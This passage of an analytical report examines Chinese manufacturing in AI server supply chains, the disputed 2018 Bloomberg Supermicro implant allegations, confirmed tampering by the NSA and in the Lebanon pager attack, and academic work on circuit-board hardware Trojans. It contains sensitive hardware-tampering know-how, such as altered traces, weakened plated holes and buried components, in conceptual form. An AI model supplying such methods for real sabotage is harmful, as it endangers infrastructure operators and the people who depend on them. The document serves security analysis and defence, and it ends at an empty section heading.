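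The shortage makes it harder to act on worries about tampering. A server maker that distrusts its fabricator needs another one with the right machines, free capacity and the customer's approval, and few fabricators now have all three. Buyers short of boards may also turn to brokers or to plants they have never inspected, which would make a board's origin harder to trace. But AI companies pay the most and get boards first, so they can insist on a particular factory more easily than most buyers can.

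### Chip substrates

Ibiden, a Japanese company, has 70% of the market for the substrates inside AI GPU packages, according to TPCA's 2025 analysis, so Chinese dominance does not extend to this component. Taiwan News makes the weaker claim of "up to 70%". Both figures come from the same pair of studies, so they do not confirm each other.

Ibiden makes its most advanced substrates in Gifu Prefecture in central Japan. Japanese and South Korean companies keep development and production of advanced substrates at home, according to Evertiq, although Japanese firms are also expanding in Singapore and Malaysia. Other suppliers include Toppan and Kyocera of Japan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea and Unimicron of Taiwan. The United States makes less than 1% of the world's substrates, by Schild's count.

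AT&S, an Austrian company, makes processor substrates in Chongqing, and Chinese board makers such as Shennan Circuits are expanding their own substrate production. But China's share of the substrates for the GPUs in an Nvidia rack is probably small, whether measured by factory location or by ownership. Every signal that enters or leaves a GPU passes through its substrate, so an attacker with access only to Chinese factories would probably be unable to tamper with one of the most useful places in the machine.

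### Board materials

Circuit boards start from laminate, a copper-clad sheet whose glass cloth, resin and copper foil come from separate industries. China is strong in ordinary grades but weaker in those that AI servers need. It is building up its own supply of foil, glass cloth and machinery. Evertiq reports that Chinese makers of high-speed materials such as M9, a grade with very low signal loss, still have trouble getting customer approval and keeping mass production stable. Japan leads in glass cloth that barely expands when heated, and in ABF, the insulating film in chip substrates.

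Victory Giant's purchases fit this pattern. The company buys most of its raw materials in China, but its largest supplier in 2025 was a South Korean maker of electronic materials. It spent RMB 1.9 billion with that supplier, up from RMB 405 million a year earlier, as its AI business grew rapidly. The material may still have been made in China, since Korean companies have plants there too.

American board plants also depend on imports. Schild testified that the United States has one copper foil producer, in South Carolina, and that it nearly closed before an American buyer took it over. A new fabricator in Texas would therefore still rely on Asian suppliers.

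Where laminate is made matters less for tampering than for supply. The maker does not know what wiring a fabricator will later etch into a sheet. A bad batch could make boards fail early, but the maker could hardly target one customer's servers unless it made a special grade for them.

### Capacitors and other passive components

Ceramic capacitors are the most numerous passive components on a server board. The four best-known makers are Murata and Taiyo Yuden of Japan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea and Yageo of Taiwan, and all four have factories in China.

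| Company | Home | Plants in China | Examples of plants elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murata | Japan | Wuxi | Japan, the Philippines, Thailand |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | South Korea | Tianjin | South Korea, the Philippines |
| Taiyo Yuden | Japan | Dongguan, Changzhou | Japan, Malaysia |
| Yageo | Taiwan | Suzhou, Dongguan | Taiwan |

Chinese companies such as Fenghua and Chaozhou Three-Circle also make ceramic capacitors, and Sunlord of Shenzhen makes inductors.

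National market shares are little help in working out where a particular server's parts were made. The server's designer usually approves several makers for the same capacitor, and the assembly plant uses whichever reel it has in stock. One server may therefore contain Murata capacitors from Fukui, Japan, while another of the same model contains Yageo capacitors from Suzhou, China. Small ceramic capacitors normally have no markings, so once one is soldered to a board, the assembly plant's records are the only way to trace it to a reel and a factory.

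An attacker at a capacitor factory would have trouble telling which parts will end up in AI servers. The capacitors leave on reels of thousands, often through a distributor, and may go into servers, cars or washing machines.

### Connectors

The leading connector makers are Amphenol and Molex, both American, and TE Connectivity, which is registered in Ireland but run mainly from the United States. All three have many plants in China. Their main Chinese competitor is Luxshare, which is based in Dongguan and also has factories in Vietnam. Foxconn's connector business, FIT, has a Taiwanese parent and does much of its manufacturing in China.

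Some connectors in AI servers are more specialized than capacitors. The cable backplane in an Nvidia rack is made for that rack, so its manufacturer, like the main board's, knows which machine it will go into. A buyer could find out which factory made these parts by asking, because there are few suppliers and the customer has approved each one. A generic power plug or fan connector, like a capacitor, could come from almost anywhere.

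### Power modules

Delta Electronics and Lite-On, both Taiwanese, make power supplies for server racks and have plants in China and elsewhere. Monolithic Power Systems and Vicor of the United States and Infineon of Germany sell the controllers and modules that lower the voltage closer to the processor. Vicor manufactures in Massachusetts. Monolithic Power Systems outsources its chip manufacturing but tests many of the chips at its own site in Chengdu, and Infineon has a packaging plant in Wuxi.

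Chinese-owned companies are also entering this market. Nvidia lists Megmeet, a power supply maker in Shenzhen, and Innoscience, a chipmaker in Suzhou, among the partners for its planned 800-volt power system. The list does not show how many of their parts end up in finished racks.

A single country of origin is especially misleading for a power module. One company may make the silicon in Taiwan, package it in Malaysia, test it in Chengdu and ship it to a module maker in Thailand. The place where somebody loads the controller's settings may matter most for tampering, and it may not be the country on the label.

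### The tiers compared

The percentages below are for 2025 unless otherwise noted in the table. The AI board percentages are minimums because they include only companies in Frost & Sullivan's top ten.

| Tier | Made in mainland China | Made by Chinese-owned companies | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare boards of every kind | Over 50%, perhaps 60% | About 38% | Fair: a lobby group's estimate for location, an industry study for ownership |
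| Boards for AI and high-performance computing | Probably most, plausibly over 80% | At least 35% in early 2025 | Weak: a ranking commissioned for a share sale, with over half the market unlisted |
| High-build-up boards for AI | Probably at least 45% in early 2025 | At least 46% in early 2025 | Weak: the same ranking, with a doubtful market total |
| Chip substrates for AI GPUs | Probably small | Probably small | Fair: one source for Ibiden's 70% |
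| Laminate, glass cloth and copper foil | Large in ordinary grades, smaller in the best | Large in ordinary grades, smaller in the best | Fair on who leads, without percentages |
| Passive components | Some from all four leading capacitor makers | None of those four | Plant locations only, not output |
| Connectors | Some from all three leading makers | None of those three, but Luxshare is large | Plant locations only, not output |
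| Power modules | Varies by step: silicon, packaging, testing, assembly | Some suppliers, including Nvidia partners | Plant locations and partner lists only |

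## The alleged server implants of 2018 and confirmed cases of hardware tampering

Nobody has publicly shown a server board that a factory in China altered to spy on its buyer. Bloomberg Businessweek alleged in October 2018 that Chinese factories had done this to boards for the American company Supermicro, but the claim remains unproven. The two best-documented cases of hardware tampering are American and Israeli operations, and in both, the attackers knew who would receive the equipment.

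### What Bloomberg alleged

Supermicro, based in San Jose, California, designs and sells servers. It had assembly plants in California, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but contractors in China made its motherboards. Bloomberg reported that a unit of the People's Liberation Army had arranged for some of these boards to carry an extra chip the size of a grain of rice.

*The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) retells the alleged operation step by step, but treats it as fact. In its account, Supermicro passed work to subcontractors when it had a backlog of orders. People claiming to represent Supermicro or the government then asked plant managers to change the board design, and bribed or threatened some of them. The added chip connected to the management controller and was meant to make the server contact outside computers and prepare the operating system to accept new code from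 them.

Bloomberg said the chips reached about 30 companies, including Apple, Amazon and a major bank. Amazon supposedly learned of them while deciding whether to buy Elemental, a video technology company that used Supermicro servers and worked for US government agencies. Apple supposedly found them in May 2015 and later removed 7,000 servers. Bloomberg also alleged that Amazon found thinner chips in Beijing, embedded in the boards' fiberglass layers.

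Adding a chip to the surface of the board would have required changes at two stages of manufacturing. The bare board would have needed wiring for the chip, and the machines that mount components would have needed instructions to place it. Theodore Markettos, a hardware security researcher at Cambridge, makes this point in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, and he thought the story technically plausible. The attackers would have needed either one subcontractor that did both jobs or help at two factories.

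If Bloomberg was right, final assembly outside China gave Supermicro's customers little protection, because the boards would have arrived with the chip already on them. But the attackers would have had trouble choosing victims. Hundreds of companies used Supermicro servers, for uses ranging from weapons systems to web hosting, and a subcontractor filling an overflow order would not normally know which customer would get a given board.

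### The denials and the audit

These denials were unusually specific, although companies have an obvious motive to deny a breach. Apple (2018) said it had never found malicious chips in any server, had never been in contact with the FBI about such an incident and was not under a gag order. It said the servers in question numbered about 2,000, not 7,000. Apple's best guess was that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which it found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a lab.

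Amazon Web Services (AWS) replied in *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article* that it had hired one outside firm to assess Elemental's security before the purchase, and that the firm's report identified no altered chips or hardware. AWS said Bloomberg had never seen the report, and denied finding altered chips or hardware in Beijing.

The US Department of Homeland Security at first said only that it had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements and, according to HSToday, cited Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as taking the same view. CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story* reports that the British agency asked anyone with credible intelligence to get in touch. Christopher Krebs, a senior department official, later went further, telling a Senate committee in *Responses to Questions for the Record* that the department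 did "not have any evidence to support the claims". This written denial is stronger evidence than the cautious first statement, because an agency with a secret to protect could have declined to answer, but it covers only what the department knew.

Bloomberg stood by its report, saying that seventeen sources, including government officials and company insiders, had confirmed the tampering (Fortune, 2018). But the hardware security specialist Joe FitzPatrick, one of the few people Bloomberg named, had doubts. According to The China Project's *Experts doubt Chinese chip-hacking story*, nearly every technical detail in the article matched something he had told one of the reporters about what an implant could do in theory. In slides for a security conference, FitzPatrick (2018) answered "yes" to whether such an attack was possible and "I don't know" to whether this one was real.

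Supermicro also hired investigators to look for the chip. Supermicro (2018) told customers that they had tested a "representative sample" of its motherboards, including the type Bloomberg had pictured, and found no malicious hardware. Menn (2018), in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards*, identifies the investigators as Nardello & Co and reports that they also checked software and design files. The design files matter because a board built from a corrupted design would still match that design in an ordinary comparison.

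Supermicro paid for the audit and did not release the report (Fleishman, 2018, *Super Micro Says Audit Found No Malicious Motherboard Components, Countering Report*). Supermicro's letter does not give the number of boards tested. Menn's source said that Nardello tested "versions" sold to Apple and Amazon, which may mean boards of the same model rather than boards from the companies' data centers. If attackers altered only some batches, tests on other boards of the same model could miss the tampering.

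### The missing specimen

In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2018) thought the attack plausible but did not believe it had happened. If someone had put malicious chips on motherboards in large numbers, he argued, a photograph would already have appeared. None of Bloomberg's seventeen sources seems to have produced one, according to ServeTheHome's *Investigating Implausible Bloomberg Supermicro Stories*. An Apple engineer who worked on the company's internal investigation said the team had no chip or board to examine ("We were given nothing," reprinted in Gizmodo Australia).

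Bloomberg's report gave many people a reason to open and inspect their servers. In *Much Ado About Hardware Implants*, written for the security company NCC Group, Rob Wood (2018) therefore expected any evidence to emerge "very soon". Five years later, the technology blog Daring Fireball (2023) noted that none had emerged and that Bloomberg had not retracted the story.

The lack of a specimen is strong evidence against mass implantation but weak evidence against a few dozen altered boards. Suppose that owners checked 300 Supermicro boards at random and had a 90% chance of spotting the chip on any board that had it. If one board in a hundred had the chip, the chance of their finding nothing would be only about 7%. If one in ten thousand had it, that chance would be about 97%. Bloomberg described something closer to mass implantation, with about 30 companies affected and thousands of servers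 removed at Apple alone.

A search of this kind is also more likely to find parts that people can see. According to Wood, an attacker who adds an implant to an existing board has to attach it with wires that a trained eye would notice. But if the attacker changes the design before fabrication, the change would be largely undetectable without the original design files. Most server owners don't have those files, so they could have looked for an unfamiliar chip on the surface but not for a misplaced wire on an inner layer.

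### The 2021 follow-up

In February 2021 the same two reporters published a second article, which described the 2018 report as part of a longer series of events. Pixel Envy (2021), a technology blog, quotes its three main allegations:

| Year | Allegation | Where the change would have been |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Thousands of US Defense Department servers sent military network data to China because of code hidden in their start-up chips | Firmware, loaded at a factory or in a later update |
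| 2014 | Hackers got into Intel's network through a server that downloaded malware from a supplier's update site | A website, after delivery |
| 2015 | The FBI warned several companies about an extra chip | Board design and board assembly |

Only the last of these concerns an added chip. Someone could have carried out the Intel attack without access to a factory, and moving production would not have stopped it.

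Supermicro's reply partly supports the Intel allegation. Supermicro (2021) said that an Intel employee had raised a question "many years ago", which it couldn't verify but took steps to address. It said it had since retired the update site. On the wider claims, Supermicro cited the US National Security Agency (NSA), which told Bloomberg it could not confirm that "this incident" had ever occurred. The NSA had said it was "befuddled" by the 2018 report.

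According to Data Center Dynamics, the second article added named people who said the FBI had briefed them, and an alleged FBI investigation of a small group of Supermicro employees that began in 2012. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, took the follow-up more seriously than the original because of those details. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, objected that it relied on anonymous or second-hand sources and did nothing to support the earlier claims about Apple and Amazon. People who attended a briefing can show that officials were worried about a chip, but proving that the chip existed would require the board or the documents.

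The firmware allegations are easier to believe than the chip allegation because altering firmware demands less of an attacker. Wood explains that many management controllers of the time did not check whether their firmware was genuine, so altering it would have been the simplest attack and would have needed no new hardware. But a customer who installs fresh firmware may erase the malicious version, which would not remove an added chip.

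China called the accusations "attempts to discredit China and Chinese enterprises". CCDCOE's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, a summary from a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center, also records that Supermicro moved its manufacturing out of China after the affair. The unproven tampering story may therefore have led Supermicro to make its boards elsewhere, while the later moves by Foxconn and Wistron had more to do with tariffs.

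### A cheap chip in a firewall

Monta Elkins, of the security company Foxguard, showed in 2019 that adding a chip to a commercial product does not require a government's resources. Elkins soldered a 5-millimeter chip onto the circuit board of a Cisco firewall, a device that filters traffic between networks, and gained control of the firewall. The chip came from a $2 hobbyist board, and the main tools cost $190, according to TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*. Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (2019) warns that a network's owner would be unlikely to notice such a chip.

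Elkins's demonstration is evidence against the view that Bloomberg's story was technically absurd. It is weaker evidence about tampering in factories, because Elkins altered one finished firewall by hand. An attacker on a production line would have to add the chip to the board's design and the placement program, then get it past optical and electrical tests on thousands of units, without causing more faulty boards or leading a worker to ask what the part was for. Elkins also didn't have to get the altered firewall to a particular buyer or hide its traffic from that buyer. Neither Elkins nor Trammell Hudson, who had run an earlier test, argued that such attacks were common. Boing Boing's *Proof-of-concept supply-chain poisoning* (2019) notes that both said ordinary software attacks can often give the same access, though not always as stealthily.

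A professional implant would cost more, but still little by an intelligence agency's standards. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) cites estimates by the hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang of tens of thousands of dollars for a simple custom chip and several hundred thousand for a more compact one. Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a state. It is harder to find people inside the factory who will help and to get the altered units to the right buyer undetected.

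### Equipment that the NSA intercepted in transit

The NSA got implants to the right buyers by tampering with equipment after it had shipped. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA newsletter from 2010 that describes how staff intercepted servers and routers on their way to surveillance targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repackaged the equipment and put it back in transit. Schneier recounts in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* that one target was the Syrian telephone company, whose Cisco routers the agency subverted in this way.

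Der Spiegel published pages from an NSA catalogue of implants in December 2013. One entry, reproduced in Schneier's *JETPLOW* (2014), describes firmware that keeps the agency's access to Cisco firewalls, including the model that Elkins later used. According to the entry, the NSA had "widely deployed" the firmware, and operators could install it remotely on a firewall they had already broken into. The entry therefore does not prove that anyone intercepted those units. Cisco responded by opening an investigation, according to its *Comment on Der Spiegel articles about NSA TAO organization*.

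The NSA changed the equipment in the intercepted shipments after final assembly, when it could see which model it had and who would receive it. Some of the changes may have been only to firmware. Nothing in the published documents suggests that the agency also needed a corrupt factory, and a secure one would not have made a router less vulnerable to tampering during shipping.

Cisco's security chief said in 2015 that, as a countermeasure, the company had started sending equipment for some sensitive customers to addresses with no connection to them. An eavesdropper could still intercept a box but could no longer tell from the address whose it was.

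The NSA also used methods other than interception. The New York Times reported in 2013 that after a foreign intelligence target ordered hardware, the American manufacturer agreed to put a back door into it before shipping. As with interception, the buyer was known. The newspaper also reported that the NSA had found ways into some commercial encryption chips, either with chipmakers' help or by exploiting flaws. If chipmakers did help, that would be tampering at a much lower tier of the supply chain, in a part that many customers use.

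### The pagers and radios in Lebanon

On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers exploded in areas of Lebanon where the armed group and political party Hezbollah is strong. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. *When Everyday Devices Become Weapons* (Sarker, Das and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacks killed at least 42 people, including two young children, and injured about 3,500.

The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company with about 40 employees. It had licensed its name to BAC Consulting, a Hungarian company, and a chain of shell companies hid who was behind the sale. In early 2024, Hezbollah's leaders had told members to replace their smartphones with pagers because they feared that Israel could track or hack the phones. The new model suited them because of its long battery life.

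Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed in November 2024 that he had approved the pager attack. Sarker and colleagues collect several early theories about the operation, including one in which Israeli agents intercepted ordinary pagers during distribution. But in December 2024, former officers of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, told the CBS program 60 Minutes that the agency had designed the pager to hold explosives and sold it through front companies.

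The attackers had become a supplier themselves, so they didn't have to corrupt one. Because they controlled the pager's design and production, no honest engineer downstream had a clean version to compare it with. A golden sample is useful only if it comes from someone the attacker does not control. An inspector who compared a pager with others from the same delivery would have found that they matched.

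The radios took longer. Sarker and colleagues write that the attackers acquired a discontinued model in 2014, set up shell companies in 2015 and began altering the radios in 2016. The paper is inconsistent about when the radios reached Lebanon, giving both 2015 and 2023. If the earlier date is right, some may have been there for nine years without anyone discovering what was inside.

A front company would have little chance of selling a complete Nvidia rack to a large cloud company, which approves its suppliers and knows them well. It might have more success selling a small module or a batch of spare parts through a broker during a shortage.

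### Why the attackers wanted to know the buyer

| Case | Where the change happened | Did the attacker know the buyer? | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro chips (alleged) | Board design and board assembly in China | Probably not for most boards | Mostly unnamed sources, no specimen |
| Elkins's firewall | A finished product on a workbench | Not relevant to the test | Working demonstration |
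| NSA interceptions | Shipping | Yes, from the address | Leaked internal documents |
| Pagers and radios | Product design, production and sale | Yes, through the sale | The explosions and accounts by former officers |

An attacker who knows the buyer can alter fewer machines. If a company of interest buys 200 servers from a production run of 20,000, an attacker at the board factory who can't tell which boards will go to that company has to alter about 100 for each one that reaches it. Each extra board adds to the risk of discovery. An attacker who intercepts the company's delivery has to alter at most 200 servers, and perhaps only one.

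Knowing the buyer also lets the attacker work out what the implant has to do. The NSA's operators knew which network a router would join, and Mossad knew that its pagers would go to Hezbollah, but a board factory may not know whether the finished server will be connected to the internet. When tampering makes a device physically dangerous, sending it to unknown buyers is also politically damaging, since the attack in Lebanon killed children even though the buyer was known.

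Tony Sager, a former NSA official, told the security journalist Brian Krebs (2018) that even a state that dominates a technology has to weigh its own risks before it plants something in it. One of China's risks is commercial, since, as Wood observes, proof of government spying through exported electronics would seriously damage the country's manufacturing economy.

But the confirmed cases also reflect the access each attacker had. The NSA could intercept American exports because they passed through territory where it could operate. China's government would struggle to intercept a truck between two factories in Texas, but it can pressure a circuit board fabricator in Guangdong. The American and Israeli cases show that attackers value knowing who the buyer is, but not that an attacker with access only to a board factory would give up.

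Brian Krebs says a well-placed source told him more than a decade earlier about a Chinese company that sold a component for internet-connected printers. The component supposedly copied every document and sent the copies to a server controlled by hackers aligned with the Chinese government. If true, the company sold a compromised part that went into many products, without targeting a particular buyer. The story is unconfirmed and rests on one unnamed source, and Krebs does not name the company.

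### Whether quieter attacks would ever come to light

These cases may be a poor guide to hardware tampering in general because they are the ones people found out about. An attacker who altered a bare board or a capacitor without being detected would leave no public case to study. The public learned about the NSA's interceptions from a leak, and about the pagers because the attackers blew them up. Neither disclosure came from a customer who had found the change by inspecting the equipment.

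Insiders also report cases whose details have never been made public. In *The Supply Chain Threat*, Richard George says he saw a number of real supply-chain attacks of various types in 41 years at the NSA. Hardware is hard to check after the fact. According to bunnie in *Supply Chain Security Talk*, full verification would mean inspecting every transistor and wire, which is impractical and would probably destroy the device.

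Hardware implants may still be discovered eventually, especially in large operations. Counterfeit equipment gives some idea of what happens when altered hardware circulates widely, because counterfeiters also want customers to notice nothing. F-Secure's *The Fake Cisco* (2020) describes an IT company whose network switches began failing after a routine software upgrade in 2019. Nobody had been looking for fakes, but an investigation of the failures found that the switches were suspected counterfeits. F-Secure also notes that counterfeits often work smoothly for a long time, so discovery may take years. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better work than counterfeiters, but they can't test an implant against every update that a manufacturer will release.

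Stolen data has to leave the victim's network, which creates another chance to discover the attack. Wood thinks unexpected network traffic is probably the easiest way to detect an attack like the one Bloomberg described, and expects that companies such as Apple and Amazon would catch it immediately. That may be too confident, since an implant could stay silent until it received a signal. But the longer an attacker uses thousands of implants to collect data, the less likely every victim is to miss the traffic. An attack at a lower-tier supplier with many buyers would also need cooperation or silence from factory staff, any of whom might talk.

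The objection is much stronger for sabotage, because monitoring the network would not reveal a part that sends nothing and waits for a trigger. Such an attack could go unnoticed until somebody used it, as the pager attack did. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence of safety, though it is no evidence that anyone has planted such parts.

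## Circuit boards and chip substrates altered during fabrication

A fabricator can alter a bare board without adding anything visible on its surface. Most such changes could weaken a signal or make the board fail early, but few could be used to steal data, because a bare board has no logic. Researchers have simulated altered wiring and built working examples with extra parts, but on much simpler boards than those in AI servers.

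### Five changes a fabricator could make

Researchers call a deliberate, hidden change to hardware a hardware Trojan. On a bare board, the obvious place for one is in the copper lines, called traces. If a fabricator narrows a trace, its resistance rises, and it may overheat and break after long use. If the fabricator moves two traces closer together, a changing signal on one induces a larger unwanted voltage on the other. This effect, called crosstalk, can corrupt a signal. It could also put a faint copy of secret data on a neighboring trace, but the attacker would need something at the end of that trace to record it.

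An extra copper connection between two wires that the designer kept apart could drain away part of a signal. It could also help an attacker steal data by linking a sensitive wire to a chip or connector, but only if the attacker controls that chip or connector. The fabricator's electrical test should find a solid connection of this kind, unless someone has also altered the list of intended connections.

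Thinner insulation brings the copper layers closer together, which changes how signals travel and makes a short circuit more likely over the years. The method is poorly suited to attacking a single wire, because one sheet of insulation covers the whole production panel and thinning it affects every trace next to it.

The plated holes that connect the layers are a common weak point even on boards that no one has tampered with. Resin expands more than copper when heated, so every cycle of heating and cooling strains the plating, and thin plating cracks sooner. An investigator who found a cracked hole would struggle to tell sabotage from bad workmanship.

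A component buried between the layers could have its own logic, which makes it the most useful of the five changes for stealing data. It is also the hardest to get right, because the component has to survive the heat and pressure of lamination, draw power from the board and connect to a useful wire, and nobody can replace it if it fails. Bloomberg's disputed 2018 report included an allegation that this had been done.

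A chip inside a circuit board is no longer suspicious in itself. One manufacturer in Jiangsu mass-produces boards with embedded power semiconductors, which it lists among its products for vehicles, and says it is the only company that does. If the technique spreads to AI servers, an inspector who finds a chip between a board's layers will have to determine whether it is the chip the design calls for.

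Four of the five tests give different answers for different changes:

| Change | Can the fabricator make it? | Does it touch a useful line? | Would it survive inspection? | Theft or failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace width or spacing | Yes, by editing the copper pattern | Yes, potentially any wire | Possibly on slow wires, less likely on fast ones | Mostly failure |
| Extra connection | Yes, by editing the copper pattern | Yes, potentially any wire | Only if it is weak or the test list is wrong too | Failure, or theft with help from another part |
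| Thinner insulation | Yes, but across a whole layer | Yes, but not one wire alone | Unlikely, because many measurements change | Failure |
| Weakened plated hole | Yes | Yes, signals and power | Possibly, because it resembles an ordinary defect | Failure |
| Buried component | Yes, with special tooling and a supply of chips | Yes, if the wiring reaches one | Hidden from a camera, but not from suitable X-ray equipment | Either |

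All five changes usually fail the remaining test, because the attacker cannot choose the buyer. That matters less if the aim is only disruption. A Vera Rubin rack holds 36 main boards, so if one board in a hundred were faulty, about 30% of racks would contain at least one faulty board. The damage would probably be modest, because the operator would swap the failed tray and restart the work from its last saved state.

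Fabricators can find wires useful for tampering without seeing the schematic. Samuel Russ, an engineer at the University of South Alabama, notes that fabrication files leave out the names of signals and parts, but that an experienced designer can still work out the basics of a board from them. To demonstrate the risk, he used commercial software to edit one board's files, adding a place for a four-pin component wired to a control link. Some fabricators of AI boards know far more about the designs. Victory Giant's engineers, for example, help design the boards years before launch. If someone there altered the design before the first prototype, the customer might approve the altered version and use it as the golden sample, the reference for checking later boards.

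### What researchers have simulated and built

Ghosh, Basak and Bhunia (2015) published the first detailed study of the problem, *How Secure Are Printed Circuit Boards Against Trojan Attacks?* They simulated attacks by a dishonest fabricator and built an example of an attack by a dishonest designer.

To study tampering by the fabricator, the researchers modeled two parallel traces, ten centimeters long, on an inner layer. Pulses of 3 volts on one trace normally induced about 0.3 volts on the other. Modest changes to the traces' size and spacing and to the insulation between them raised the induced voltage to about 1.4 volts, and the signal took more than twice as long to arrive. In a version with four traces, switching three in the same direction at once induced 3.1 volts on the fourth, about as much as the signal itself.

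Ghosh and colleagues argued that ordinary tests would miss such a change because the worst interference needs a rare combination of signals. With three neighboring traces that can each rise or fall, only two of the eight combinations cause it. But both are common on a busy link. If the traces carry random data, each one rises in a quarter of clock cycles, so all three rise together in one cycle out of 64 and fall together equally often. That is about once every 32 cycles in total, or nearly seven million times a second at the simulated speed of 220 million cycles per second. A factory test that sent real data down the link would show errors almost immediately. The change could stay hidden only among traces that seldom switch together.

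Harrison and colleagues also point out that Ghosh's team did not turn the crosstalk into a working attack on a complete system. Error-checking codes can catch the corruption on a wire that carries data, but no such defense is readily available for a wire that interrupts a processor or controls an analog circuit.

Ghosh's team built a fan controller on a two-layer board as their example. They added a few ordinary parts that disconnected the temperature sensor after a delay. The controller then read a very low temperature and slowed the fan. This worked, but it needed extra parts and a customer with no trusted design to compare the board with, so it is weak evidence about a fabricator working from someone else's design. An AI server would also be harder to overheat this way, because its GPUs measure their own temperature and slow down or shut off when they get too hot.

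McGuire, Ogras and Ozev (2019), in *PCB Hardware Trojans*, analyzed further kinds of alteration and concluded that traditional tests can't detect some of them. They also found that the most damaging ones can be addressed by adding special test sequences and redesigning the board with more test points, where a tester can reach the wiring. However, extra test points take up space on a crowded board, can disturb the fastest signals, and give anyone with physical access more places to attach a probe. The designer also has to add them before the board goes into production.

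McGuire and colleagues proposed thinning a trace so that it eventually breaks through electromigration, the gradual movement of metal atoms under a strong current. Harrison and colleagues describe the time of failure as "(somewhat) predictable". In a server, it would probably be less predictable than an attacker would like. In the usual formula, a conductor's lifetime is proportional to e^(E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an energy barrier, about 0.9 electronvolts for copper. A trace at 90°C would last less than half as long as the same trace at 80°C, so identical boards in cooler and warmer racks could fail many months apart. These failures would cost the operator money, but they would not shut down a data center on a chosen day. That would require a component that can be triggered by a signal, in addition to the altered copper.

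Researchers have also generated altered designs in bulk, so that different detection methods can be tested on the same examples. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* describes software that combined five triggers (conditions that start an attack) with three payloads (what the attack then does). It inserted every combination into ten open-source board designs, producing 150 altered designs. Most of the originals had two or four layers, and the largest had 12 layers and 569 components. The software checked that the new wiring connected properly and broke no design rules, but nobody manufactured the altered boards.

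The same team did manufacture one simple board, on which two small processors drove LEDs and numeric displays, and put five Trojans in it. Activating a Trojan raised the board's current by at most 3.5%, which the researchers thought would go unnoticed without a reference measurement. If the board drew one watt, the Trojan would add at most 0.035 watts, or about one part in 100,000 of the power drawn by a 4,000-watt AI server main board. Measuring the AI server board's total current would therefore be very unlikely to reveal an added circuit of this size.

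All 150 designs and the manufactured board contain extra components. The team left boards with altered wiring but no added parts to future work, although a fabricator could hide that kind of change most easily. A detection method that does well on these examples could still miss a narrowed trace.

Later work for the US Air Force tested attacks on real computers. *PCB-Level Trojan Insertion System* (Bhunia, 2022) describes connecting a separate board with a programmable chip to commercial PC motherboards and a single-board computer. Events such as plugging in a USB device triggered attacks that froze the computer, changed its fan speed, or leaked audio or network data. The experiments show that someone who can reach the right wires on a motherboard can make the computer fail and steal data from it. But the attacking hardware was outside the motherboard, so the experiments do not show that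 a fabricator could hide the necessary circuit.

Recent research has looked at triggers from outside the machine. In *SenTrojan* (2026), a physical signal activates hidden behavior in an analog sensor without any access to the software. *Modeling of Hardware Trojan-Based IEMI Backscattering System Using EM/Circuit Co-Simulation* simulates a Trojan in a board's traces that leaks data only when someone aims a radio signal at the board, with the traces acting as the antenna.

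These designs suggest a partial way around the targeting problem. An attacker could alter many boards and then activate only the ones in a building that an accomplice can get close to. But the accomplice would have to get a signal through the walls of a guarded data center and the metal of a rack, and someone could still find the other altered boards. *SenTrojan* notes that researchers have explored board-level security less than chip-level security, which partly explains the shortage of experiments on complex boards.

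### More layers and tighter tolerances

AI server boards have dozens of layers, far more than the boards in these experiments, and at least one manufacturer in China says it can make boards with more than 100. Whether the extra layers help an attacker depends mostly on how fast the signals are on the wire being attacked.

On the fastest links, a large change would probably distort signals enough to cause errors when the assembly plant tested the server at full speed. These links depend on a steady impedance, the ratio of voltage to current as a signal travels along a trace. Doubling the width of a typical 50-ohm inner trace would lower its impedance to about 33 ohms, but customers commonly require impedance to be within 10% of the target. The fastest signals in an AI server also switch more than a hundred times as often as those Ghosh and colleagues simulated, which leaves much less room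 for delay or interference.

A smaller change could stay within tolerance but leave a link with less margin, so that it starts to fail as the board ages or heats up. But high-speed links count and correct their own errors, so an operator with thousands of identical racks can see that one batch of boards has more errors than the others, whether the cause is sabotage or a manufacturing fault such as a badly mixed plating bath.

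An attacker has more freedom to alter wires that carry slow signals, such as a line that resets a chip or reports a temperature. These lines can tolerate large changes in width and spacing because their signals have plenty of time to settle, and they may have no error-checking code. With dozens of layers, a fabricator has more places to route a small change past such a line, and the layers above and below hide the change from a camera. The extra layers are therefore most useful for tampering with control functions, which would make the machine stop or misbehave.

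Power wiring is relatively hard to sabotage. Current reaches a GPU through broad sheets of copper and many plated holes in parallel, so weakening one hole does little. Weakening enough holes to matter would raise the resistance of the whole path, which the assembly plant could measure.

Complexity also makes accidental defects more common, and an attacker could pass off deliberate ones as accidents. Manufacturers expect some of these boards to fail, particularly early in a product's life. But each failed board is expensive, especially once the GPUs are on it, so both the fabricator and its customer have a reason to cut some open and find out why they failed. The fabricator could also lose business if its failure rate rose much above a competitor's.

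The experiments support only part of this argument, because none involved a board with dozens of layers. Ghosh and colleagues judged that optical and X-ray inspection would be very unlikely to find their changes on boards with more than four layers, but they did not measure a detection rate. Harrison and colleagues found little research on how subtle a board attack can be. The most informative experiment would be to alter a few modern server boards during production, mix them with normal ones, and give them all to an assembly plant without revealing which were altered.

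### Are boards the easiest place to attack?

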